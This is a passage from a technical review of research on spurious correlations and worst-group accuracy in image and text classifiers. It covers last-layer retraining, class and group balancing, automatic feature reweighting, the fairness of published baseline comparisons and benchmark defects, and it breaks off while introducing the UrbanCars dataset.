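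Retraining the last layer on examples the network had already seen worked less well, especially on CelebA and CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the features of the minority examples among them no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group. This fits the memorization account. If the network has memorized a photo of a blond man, its features for that photo already fit the label, so a new last layer learns little from it about other blond men.

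### Do robust methods produce better features?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to compare the features that different training methods produce. They trained networks with ERM, class-based and group-based reweighting, and group DRO, then retrained the last layer of each network with DFR. If a robust method had produced better features, its advantage should have remained after this step.

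Retraining the last layer mostly eliminated the gap between ERM and the robust methods. On Waterbirds, it changed worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM and from 90.6% to 90.0% for group DRO. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no robust method was more than 1 to 2 points better than ERM after retraining. The X-rays had no training group labels, so that comparison covered only ERM and class-based reweighting. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO models, except on the satellite images, where the test images were newer than the training images. The last layers of the models that did not improve were evidently already close to optimal.

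The same test helps explain why early stopping and strong regularization matter so much for reweighting. Izmailov and colleagues found that reweighted networks did much better with early stopping on several datasets, but the difference largely vanished after last-layer retraining. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings they tried before retraining, and the highest after it. Long training had apparently spoiled the last layer's weights but left the features usable.

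Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning, though. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, so ImageNet already supplied most of the useful features. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got only 73.1% with ImageNet features, compared with 88.3% after training on CelebA. The close agreement between methods on CelebA is therefore better evidence that they learn equally useful features.

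Choices such as the network and the pretraining data affected the features more than the training method did. With the larger ConvNeXt networks and more pretraining data, ERM followed by DFR reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. On every dataset except the chest X-rays, networks with higher average accuracy before retraining tended to have higher worst-group accuracy afterwards.

The scores and networks in both papers are now outdated, but DFR is still used as a reference method. Izmailov and colleagues did not include SUBG in their comparison, so the evidence that SUBG also works mainly through the last layer comes from the DFR variants in the table above.

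### Class-balanced retraining and the "free lunch"

DFR still needs group labels for the held-out data. In their 2023 paper, LaBonte and colleagues asked what remains of its benefit without them. They retrained the last layer on half the validation set, either as it was or with class-balanced sampling:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
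| Class-balanced ERM on all the data | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Retraining without balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced retraining | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Group-balanced retraining (their version of DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Class-balanced retraining averaged 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without class balancing. The gap comes mainly from CelebA and CivilComments, which have the most unequal classes. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal, class balancing changed nothing.

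The balance of the data used for the last layer mattered far more than the balance of the data used for the features. The two retrained models in the middle rows started from the same class-balanced network. On CelebA, retraining without balancing removed the benefit of class-balanced training and left worst-group accuracy about as low as after ordinary ERM (44.1%). Class-balanced retraining worked almost as well after unbalanced ERM as after class-balanced training, with 71.1% on CelebA and 78.4% on CivilComments.

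LaBonte and colleagues then asked whether a developer with only a training set should hold some of it back. They trained a network on 95% of the data and retrained its last layer on the other 5%, with class-balanced sampling in both stages. Compared with training on all the data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it stayed at about 72%, although the best of four splits reached 77.4%. This is unsurprising because 5% of the Waterbirds training set contains only about three waterbirds on land.

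They called the improvement a "free lunch" because it required no additional data or labels. The two parts of the data had the same imbalance, so it was unclear why training on one and retraining on the other should be better than training on both.

### Neural collapse and large margins do not explain it

In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, published an attempt to solve this puzzle. Their initial hypothesis combined two known effects of long training.

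Neural collapse is the tendency of a network's features for each class to converge on the class average. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training waterbirds are on water, so the average for this class mostly reflects waterbirds on water. A last layer that separates the class averages would then rely on the background. Held-out examples do not collapse this way, so retraining the last layer on them could produce a different boundary. With enough retraining, the last layer would approach the maximum-margin classifier, which has the best worst-group accuracy under certain theoretical conditions.

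To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues compared how widely features vary within classes and between them:

$$NC_1=\frac1K\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{within}\,\Sigma_{between}^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here K is the number of classes, the two matrices are the covariances within classes and between class averages, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse means NC₁ is zero. On all four benchmarks, NC₁ fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when training lasted more than three times as long as usual. Its values were similar on training and held-out data.

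This measurement may miss some collapse. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 features for a ResNet-50, which equals 2,048 at each of 49 image positions. A standard ResNet-50 averages each feature over these positions before its last layer, and the averages could collapse even if the features at individual positions do not.

The evidence against the margin explanation is stronger. In theory, when gradient descent trains a classifier, the distance between its direction and that of the maximum-margin classifier can shrink as slowly as (ln ln t)/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 steps reduces this expression by only 12%. In the experiments, the retrained last layer was still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, so any advantages of that classifier cannot explain the retrained layer's success.

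Hill and colleagues also found only weak to moderate correlations, from −0.14 to 0.53, between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy. This is weaker evidence because they calculated the margins only from correctly classified examples and did not divide them by the length of the weight vector, so the margins do not measure distance from the decision boundary.

### Varying the balance of both stages

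Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out data is better balanced than the training data. They defined the group ratio as the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples, and set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 separately for each stage. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also used the held-out data to train the ERM models that were not retrained. On Waterbirds, for example, they compared ERM on all the data with ERM on 80% followed by retraining on the other 20%.

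Retraining the last layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the original training data, and reduced it when the ratio was lower. A last layer retrained at a given ratio performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. Swin Transformers gave similar results on the two image datasets. MultiNLI was a partial exception because worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

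Hill and colleagues set the ratios themselves and kept the amount of data fixed, so their result is evidence that balance causes the gains. It also shows that retraining on new data is not enough by itself, at least when both stages subsample to equalize the classes.

They also report correlations between the worst-group accuracy of ERM models and retrained models, which averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The individual coefficients are:

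| Group ratio of held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.740 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.999 | 0.757 |
| 0.2 | 0.961 | 0.348 | 0.998 | 0.786 |
| 0.5 | 0.937 | 0.820 | 0.996 | 0.823 |
| 1.0 | 0.898 | 0.834 | 0.995 | 0.871 |

These coefficients support the explanation less than they appear to. Each is for one held-out ratio, so it must describe the effect of changing the training data's ratio. A high value means that retrained models also do better when the first stage was better balanced. Since the new last layer is trained on equally balanced data in each case, that improvement has to come through the features. The coefficients do not show how large the improvement is, and the results without minority groups in the first stage suggest that it can be small. If each coefficient is calculated from five average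 scores, only values above about 0.88 are significant at the 5% level. All the values for Waterbirds and CivilComments are above this threshold, but only one for CelebA and none for MultiNLI.

### What was behind the free lunch?

On the unmodified benchmarks, Hill and colleagues found that retraining without class balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's. They attribute the earlier success mainly to the starting model. Class-balanced sampling makes worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments during long training, so the 2023 baseline was unusually weak. Retraining restored its worst-group accuracy to about that of a network trained with the best form of class balancing. On Waterbirds, retraining in the 2023 experiments mostly used validation data, in which each class is split evenly between the backgrounds.

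This explains the size of the gains but also limits the claim about balance. In the split experiment on CivilComments, both stages drew from equally imbalanced data with the same class-balanced sampling, and retraining still gained 20 points, so better nominal balance cannot be the reason. Hill and colleagues attribute the collapse to how ERM training proceeds, and a linear layer on fixed features does not have the same instability. The first network had probably memorized the rare training examples, so they had little influence on its last layer. Held-out examples are new to the network, so balancing them has an effect again.

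The choice of examples may matter too. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues tested selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which adjusts the last layer on a few held-out examples. One version picks the examples on which the final network disagrees most with an earlier stage of its training. On CelebA, only about 2% of the selected examples were blond men, compared with 1% of the whole held-out set and 25% of a group-balanced set. Worst-group accuracy was still 83.9%, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set.

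Part of this difference probably comes from tuning, since SELF used validation group labels to choose its settings, while class-balanced retraining used fixed ones. Even randomly selected examples gave 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs. Group balance is the best-supported cause of the gains, but it does not determine worst-group accuracy by itself.

### How automatic feature reweighting balances the groups

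*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes another way to retrain the last layer without training group labels. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) holds back part of the training set, trains a network on the rest with ERM, and retrains its last layer on the held-back part with a weighted loss. Example i gets the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}},$$

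where p̂ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct class, β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ is a setting that is zero or larger. If γ = 0, every class has the same total weight and the method is class-balanced loss weighting. With a larger γ, examples that the ERM model predicts badly gain weight.

This balances the groups implicitly because the ERM model is less sure about minority examples. Take one class, and suppose for simplicity that all its majority examples have the same probability p̂_maj and all its minority examples have p̂_min. The total weights of the two groups then have the ratio

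$$\frac{\text{minority weight}}{\text{majority weight}}=\frac{n_{min}}{n_{maj}}\,e^{\gamma(\hat p_{maj}-\hat p_{min})}.$$

Suppose the ERM model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for waterbirds on water and 0.50 for waterbirds on land (invented figures). If the groups have the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land have 5% of the class's weight at γ = 0, 24% at γ = 4 and 50% at about γ = 6.5. At γ = 10 they have 83%, so a large γ can unbalance the class in the other direction. The AFR paper finds that weighting makes the groups in Waterbirds more balanced for a broad range of γ.

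The formula also shows why AFR needs held-out data. If the network has fitted every training example with near certainty, all the probabilities are close to 1 and the weights differ only by class. Like JTT, AFR treats a bad prediction as a sign that an example belongs to a minority group, so mislabelled examples also gain weight. This effect is limited because no weight can be more than e^γ times another in the same class.

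### When the features are the problem

A new last layer can use only the information in the features. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 images, too few to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, which is much larger, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining.

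Reliance on texture is harder to correct than reliance on background. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by their texture. When texture and shape conflicted, a ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%, but was much less accurate on ordinary photographs. The last layer therefore accounted for only a small part of the preference for texture.

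DFR can also leave some reliance on the background. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network with DFR on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, it still assigned 11.2% of test images to the class of the background instead of the object, down from 14.8%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports a similar limit for medical data, where DFR could improve performance on the worst group but the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

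Higher worst-group accuracy after retraining does not prove that a model has stopped using the spurious feature. The type of shift may also matter, and Yang and colleagues compared balanced features with balanced classifiers under several types.

Sometimes the network has learned the core feature but loses it before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. If DFR fails, the core feature may still be in an earlier layer, in which case the network does not need to learn new features.

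## Were the published comparisons fair?

Last-layer retraining looked like a free lunch partly because it started from an unusually weak network. Comparisons between whole methods can go wrong in the same way, since any method's lead over ERM grows when ERM does badly. A fair comparison has to hold at least six things equal:

- the group labels each method uses, whether to train the network, refit its last layer or choose settings
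- the tuning budget, meaning both the number of settings tried and their range
- the backbone, meaning the network and the data it was pretrained on
- the rule for when to stop training
- the number of random seeds
- the version of the dataset and its split into training, validation and test data.

The question of fair comparison came up earlier in research on domain generalization, where a model must work in environments its training data did not cover. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gave every method the same random hyperparameter search and compared several rules for model selection. Carefully tuned ERM did about as well as the specialized methods.

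### JTT's lead over ERM

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, show Just Train Twice (JTT) far ahead of ERM. Two studies that tuned both methods themselves found almost no lead, or a deficit. The scores are worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Figures from | Waterbirds: ERM | JTT | Lead | CelebA: ERM | JTT | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 72.6 | 86.7 | 14.1 | 47.2 | 81.1 | 33.9 |
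| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 85.6 | 0.1 | 79.7 | 75.6 | −4.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1 | 71.2 | 2.1 | 57.6 | 48.3 | −9.3 |

From the first row to the second, ERM gains 12.9 points on Waterbirds, while JTT changes by 1.1. On CelebA, ERM gains 32.5 points and JTT loses 5.5. Most of JTT's advantage in the first row therefore comes from ERM's low scores.

The JTT scores in the first row are those Liu and colleagues published when they introduced the method in 2021, and the ERM scores appear to come from the same paper. Li and colleagues also use the 72.6% score as the baseline for testing the parts of their own method. If they took that score from another paper, the 15-point gain they attribute to one of those parts is measured against a network that another lab trained.

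Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for ERM and could stop each run at any epoch, which gave up to 3,000 candidates on CelebA. They used validation group labels to pick the best candidate. The five best ERM settings on CelebA all used the largest batch size and the second-strongest of five weight decays. Strong regularization can't fully explain ERM's result, because Sagawa and colleagues also tuned ERM's penalty and stopping point on CelebA in 2019 and reached only 47.8%. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, which may account for some of the difference. JTT's deficit of 4.1 points is about the size of its standard error, because its five runs varied widely.

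Yang and colleagues used no group labels in this comparison, even for validation. Their search ranges may also have put JTT at a disadvantage. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, which reuses these ranges, lists a first stage of at least a fifth of total training. With 30,000 steps and batches of at least 64 images, that is at least 2.4 epochs on CelebA, whereas Liu and colleagues used one. A longer first stage can leave fewer useful mistakes for the second stage to learn from. The list also includes no weight decay for image models, so ERM could not use the strong penalty that Idrissi and colleagues selected.

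A developer might get about 47% on CelebA from ERM with fairly standard training, but ERM can reach about 80% when somebody has labelled the validation groups and searched hyperparameters widely. If JTT gets those labels and a thorough search but is compared with ERM's lower score, part of its lead comes from the tuning.

### Twenty methods under one protocol

The broadest comparison is SubpopBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues. It covers 20 methods and 12 datasets, six of images, two of text and four from medicine. For each method and dataset, they drew 16 random combinations of settings, used the validation set to choose one, and trained again with three new seeds. In total, they trained more than 10,000 models.

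Their main results assume that nobody has labelled the groups, either for training or for validation. Methods that normally work on groups then work on classes instead. Group DRO, for example, minimizes the loss of the worst class. Another method, LISA, becomes identical to Mixup, which trains on blends of random pairs of examples, and the two have the same scores on all 12 datasets. The table shows average worst-group accuracy for some of the methods. The last column recalculates the average without Waterbirds:

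| Method | All 12 datasets | Without Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| JTT | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Class-based loss weighting | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Class-balanced sampling (RWY) | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| Group DRO, applied to classes | 64.5 | 63.7 |
| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 66.1 | 65.1 |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR), applied to classes | 66.2 | 64.2 |

In SubpopBench, balanced sampling and group DRO are only 0.2 points apart, so the main finding of Idrissi and colleagues also holds for classes under a different protocol. But none of the 20 methods in SubpopBench discards data, so it has no result for SUBY or SUBG.

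DFR ranks first only because of Waterbirds, where it scored 89.0% and balanced sampling scored 70.0%. Its last layer was probably refit on balanced groups, even though no one supplied group labels, because the validation set is evenly split. CRT also refits the last layer, with balanced classes, but scored only 76.3% on Waterbirds. Over the other 11 datasets, CRT is ahead of DFR.

The averages also obscure large differences between datasets. Balanced sampling beats ERM by 4.4 points on average, but two datasets account for 92% of that lead. It raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA. It did worse than ERM on four of the twelve datasets.

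### Results by type of shift

Yang and colleagues explain this unevenness by the type of shift between training and test data. They measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the normalized mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y,

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. The value is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. From the group sizes given earlier, it comes to 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI.

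When the datasets were sorted by their dominant type of shift, existing methods consistently beat ERM on those with spurious correlations or class imbalance. The methods brought little improvement under attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare, and did worse than ERM under attribute generalization, where the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training.

To find out which part of the network benefits from balancing, Yang and colleagues trained the features and the last layer separately. For each part, they used ordinary training, balanced sampling or loss weighting. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points:

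| Dominant shift | Balanced training of the features | Balanced training of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations, this agrees with the last-layer experiments of Kirichenko and Izmailov. Yang and colleagues also conclude that ERM's features are good enough only for certain shifts, because balanced feature learning helped under attribute imbalance. But the gain was 1.1 points, and individual results on these datasets often vary that much between seeds. Their experiments use no group labels unless stated otherwise, and without those labels, balancing here means balancing the classes. Class balancing doesn't change the share of a rare attribute value within each class, so it is a weak test of how much group-balanced training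 could improve the features.

### Choosing when to stop without group labels

Yang and colleagues also tested other stopping rules besides worst-class and overall accuracy. The table gives the loss in worst-group accuracy relative to the best stopping point, in percentage points, with the average taken over six datasets:

| Quantity used to choose the stopping point | Average loss | CelebA | CheXpert |
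|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Worst-class F1 score | 5.1 | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and the area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. Overall accuracy looks somewhat worse on these six datasets than on all twelve. Any ranking of methods that uses overall accuracy to select models may therefore depend more on the stopping rule than on the methods.

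### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it reports only worst-group accuracy. Every group lies within a single class, so worst-group accuracy is a kind of recall, the share of a group's members that the model assigns to the correct class. It does not directly measure precision, the share of the model's predictions for a class that are correct.

About 149 of every 1,000 people in the CelebA training set are blond. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model correctly labels 80% of them as blond and wrongly labels 2% of the others as blond. It makes 119 correct and 17 wrong predictions of "blond", so its precision is 88%. A second model that correctly labels 92% of blond people but mislabels 9% of the others makes 137 correct and 77 wrong predictions, so its precision is 64%. The second model probably classifies more blond men correctly and could have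 much better worst-group accuracy despite its lower precision.

Across their trained models, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision. They call the trade-off fundamental, which may be too strong because better features could improve both measures. Making a model more likely to predict the rare class does produce this pattern, though. The finding still matters for a medical test, where low precision means many false alarms.

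### Which methods use which labels?

A method can use group labels at three points, and papers often record only the first. First, RWG, SUBG and group DRO use them to set the training weights. Second, DFR uses them to balance the held-out data on which it trains a new last layer. Third, almost every published method uses them to choose its settings and stopping point.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists these uses separately. It marks JTT and automatic feature reweighting (AFR) as using validation group labels for selection, and DFR as using them for both fitting and selection. Li and colleagues mark JTT and AFR as using no group labels, although the JTT scores they report depended on group labels. Without those labels, JTT scored 62.5% on Waterbirds, 10 points below the ERM score in the same table, although that ERM score may also have depended on group labels.

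Li and colleagues' method uses no group labels. It estimates which features of a trained network are spurious and learns a transformation that suppresses them. But it learns this transformation on the validation set, so on Waterbirds it can benefit from that set's even split between backgrounds, as LaBonte and colleagues' unbalanced last-layer retraining did.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues held the features fixed and fitted the last layer to group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data, and on CelebA it was 87.6% and 89.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the large gap on Waterbirds to the 56 training images in its smallest group. But Kirichenko and colleagues reached 90.2% on Waterbirds with training data, so the gap also depends on the features and the fitting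 procedure.

Giving every method the same labels also affects some methods more than others. According to Yang and colleagues, group labels for the training data greatly help group DRO but don't help ERM or JTT, which ignore them. On CelebA, group DRO scored 68.3% without any group labels, and 89.0% with group labels and the model chosen on the test set. Restricting every method to class labels is therefore a fair comparison for someone who has only those labels, but it provides little evidence of how well group DRO performs its intended task.

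### Defects in the benchmarks

A comparison can treat all methods alike and still suffer from a flawed dataset. Some birds in Waterbirds are mislabelled, which limits how high a score can meaningfully go. If 3% of the labels in a group were wrong, a model that recognized every bird correctly would score only 97%. Small differences between methods near the top may then reflect which model reproduces the labelling errors.

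The Waterbirds validation set is a second problem. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, point out that it follows the test distribution instead of the training distribution. Choosing a model on it therefore amounts to knowing the future shift in advance. They measured the value of such knowledge on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial damage such as noise or blur. From the same pool of trained models, they selected one in three different ways:

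| Images used to select the model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Undamaged images | 24.0% |
| Images with other kinds of damage | 14.8% |
| Images with the same kind of damage as the test set | 12.2% |

Knowing the type of damage halved the error without any further training of the models. The experiment did not involve groups, so the effect may not be the same size on Waterbirds. A developer whose validation data resemble the training data should still expect lower scores than those published for Waterbirds.

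A third problem is that CivilComments exists in two versions, one with a single identity attribute and 133,782 test comments, and one with eight attributes and 71,854. Kirichenko and colleagues report 70.1% for DFR on the eight-attribute version, while LaBonte and colleagues report 81.8% for their variant of DFR on the single-attribute version. This gap of nearly 12 points is larger than the difference between most methods in a typical results table, though the dataset version may not explain all of it because the implementations also differ.

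This ambiguity matters because CivilComments largely determines the rankings in two recent papers. Li and colleagues report that their method averages 82.0% over four datasets, just ahead of group DRO and 0.5 points ahead of DFR. Without CivilComments, it averages 82.8%, behind DFR at 85.3% and group DRO at 86.0%. Wang and colleagues report that ProME averages 87.0% over three datasets, compared with 83.8% for DFR. It leads DFR by 0.2 points on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 8.6 on CivilComments. Wang and colleagues evaluated ProME on CivilComments with 16 identity groups but took the score for RWG from Idrissi and colleagues, whose dataset table lists the version with a single attribute.

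### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Four papers from these two years illustrate how differently researchers handle baselines. They are examples and not a representative sample:

| Paper | Simple balancing among the baselines | Where baseline scores come from | Treatment of group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | none | apparently mostly other papers | lists JTT and AFR as using none |
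| *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* | group-balanced sampling | mostly other papers, with some reruns | available to every method for training and validation |
| Wang and colleagues | group-balanced sampling | other papers, plus controlled tests | sorts methods by the labels they use |
| Hanselle and colleagues | group-based loss weighting | reruns under one recipe | reports results with and without selection on labelled groups |

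None of the four includes SUBG, the best balancing method on average in the 2021 comparison. Hill and colleagues included it in their 2025 study of last-layer retraining.

Leaving out simple balancing baselines can make a new method look stronger than it is. On CheXpert, Li and colleagues report 70.2% for their own method, 60.4% for JTT and 31.2% for ERM. They followed the data preparation and groups of SubpopBench, so the scores are comparable. In SubpopBench, class-balanced sampling reached 74.3% without any group labels, class-based loss weighting 73.7% and DFR 75.8%. Li and colleagues' table includes none of these three methods, all of which score higher than theirs. ERM also scored 41.7% in SubpopBench, 10.5 points more than in their table, so part of their method's 39-point gain over ERM comes from a weaker ERM baseline.

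A comparison can include a balancing baseline and still be unfair if the baseline's score is unusually low. The embedding-regularization paper, whose method is called SCER, copies a score of 77.7% for group-balanced sampling on Waterbirds from Yang and colleagues. SCER's 91.2% is 13.5 points higher. Idrissi and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same kind of balancing and 89.1% with SUBG, which would reduce the lead to 3.6 and 2.1 points, respectively. The copied score for group DRO is 78.6%, but Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% in 2019. The use of these low scores may not have been deliberate, since SubpopBench offers a convenient set of scores under one protocol.

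Copied and rerun baselines also perform differently in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. The paper takes the Waterbirds and CelebA scores of two rival methods, PDE and ElRep, from those methods' own papers, and these scores are within 2.4 points of SCER's. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with indoor and outdoor backgrounds, it reports new runs in which PDE scored 78.1% and ElRep 72.1%, both below ERM's 82.6%. The rivals may really fail on this dataset, but they may also have needed different tuning. To its credit, the paper publishes its search ranges, states which labels each method uses and treats the two versions of CivilComments as separate datasets.

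Wang and colleagues say openly that their main table contains "reported rather than controlled comparisons". They also ran a controlled test of their own idea on Waterbirds. ProME first divides the training examples into two sets, according to how strongly the network's features support the correct label, and penalizes differences between the sets. It then refits the last layer on group-balanced validation data. They changed one element of the first stage at a time and measured worst-group accuracy before and after the refit, with three seeds each:

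| First stage | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ProME | 78.9 ± 3.6% | 90.3 ± 1.8% |
| Examples divided by their loss | 81.2 ± 1.1% | 91.6 ± 1.2% |
| No penalty | 73.0 ± 1.0% | 90.7 ± 1.7% |
| Examples divided using a separate, fixed network | 69.0 ± 3.4% | 90.6 ± 1.0% |

The four versions differ by up to 12.2 points before the refit and by at most 1.3 points after it, when ProME has the lowest average. The first stage therefore made no measurable difference to the final result on Waterbirds. This is hard to see from the main table, where ProME ranks first on that dataset.

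Hanselle and colleagues retrained ERM, group-based loss weighting and group DRO on Waterbirds with the same network, learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three seeds, with the usual group DRO algorithm at its smallest step size:

| Method | Final model | Best epoch by worst-group validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.6 ± 1.3% | 76.6 ± 1.3% |
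| Group-based loss weighting | 80.6 ± 2.7% | 81.3 ± 1.6% |
| Group DRO | 81.4 ± 2.4% | 82.2 ± 1.1% |

Weighting and group DRO are less than one point apart in both columns, well within the variation between seeds. A version of group DRO that recalculates the group weights from scratch for each batch scored about 2 points lower. The smallest group is missing from about a fifth of the batches, and this version then shifts weight to the worst group present. Two implementations of the same objective can therefore differ by more than group DRO and weighting do.

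Hanselle and colleagues used one fixed recipe instead of tuning each method, so all these scores are, as they acknowledge, well below Sagawa and colleagues' 91.4%. The recipe's weight decay is only 0.0001, while loss weighting and group DRO tend to need strong regularization in long training. A recipe that suits ERM or SUBG can hold back such methods, so giving each method the same tuning budget is usually fairer.

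Training length can also distort a comparison. In a pilot study on CIFAR-10 with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, Hanselle and colleagues compared Mixup with ERM. Mixup's advantage was 1.8 points after 60 epochs, 5.9 after 120 and 7.2 after 180. It was only 1.9 points when they chose the length of each run on validation data, because most of the apparent gain came from training ERM past its best point. Cutting runs short to save compute was also misleading, since the ranking of settings after 20 epochs was nearly the reverse of the ranking after 180 (rank correlation −0.8). A search that dropped weak runs early would have discarded the setting that ended up best.

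## When does balancing fail?

The four usual benchmarks suit balancing because every group has at least 56 training examples, most studies record a single attribute, and the group labels are largely correct. Even so, balancing fell well short of group DRO on MultiNLI, and class subsampling did badly on Waterbirds. Balancing has further problems on datasets without these advantages.

### Groups with no training examples

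Balancing fails when a group has no examples. SUBG cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so it discards the whole dataset. Loss weighting divides by the group's share of the data, which is zero, and balanced sampling would have to draw from an empty set.

Balancing cannot correct for a group that is missing from the training data. Suppose the Waterbirds dataset had no waterbirds on land. If the other three groups were equal in size, half the birds on water would be waterbirds, but every bird on land would be a landbird. A model could label every bird with a waterbird's shape a waterbird, or only those that also have water behind them. Both rules would fit the training data perfectly, because they give different labels only to waterbirds on land, which the data does not contain.

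No choice of weights can determine which rule is right. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites the more general point that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. In SubpopBench, existing methods did worse than ERM when the test data contained attribute values absent from training.

Even when a group is empty, the network may still have learned the core feature, as it did when Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds without any mismatched backgrounds. But the training set lacked data that could teach the last layer to ignore the background. Editing existing images, for example by replacing the background and keeping the label, can supply such data and fill the empty group, as long as the editing does not leave a new clue to the label. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that generative models increasingly produce these edits.

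### Several attributes multiply the groups

Each binary attribute doubles the number of groups, so two classes and ten binary attributes make 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups. CelebA's 162,770 training images would average about 79 per group, and real groups are far from even in size.

Suppose instead that the two classes are equally large, that each attribute has its usual value in 95% of each class, and that the attributes are independent within a class. With k attributes, the rarest group makes up 0.05ᵏ of its class. For n examples, SUBG then keeps about

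$$2^{k+1}\cdot\frac n2\cdot 0.05^k=0.1^k\,n.$$

Each further attribute therefore costs 90% of the remaining data. For a dataset the size of CelebA:

| Attributes | Groups | Expected size of the rarest group | Kept by SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4,069 | 16,277 |
| 2 | 8 | 203 | 1,628 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 163 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.5 | usually none |
| 10 | 2,048 | almost 0 | none |

Loss weighting keeps all the data, but with three attributes, each example in the rarest group would count 6,859 times as much as one in the largest group.

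### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

To avoid this, a developer might balance only the attributes that seem most important. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens to the others. In its UrbanCars dataset, the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears against an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The test set is balanced.

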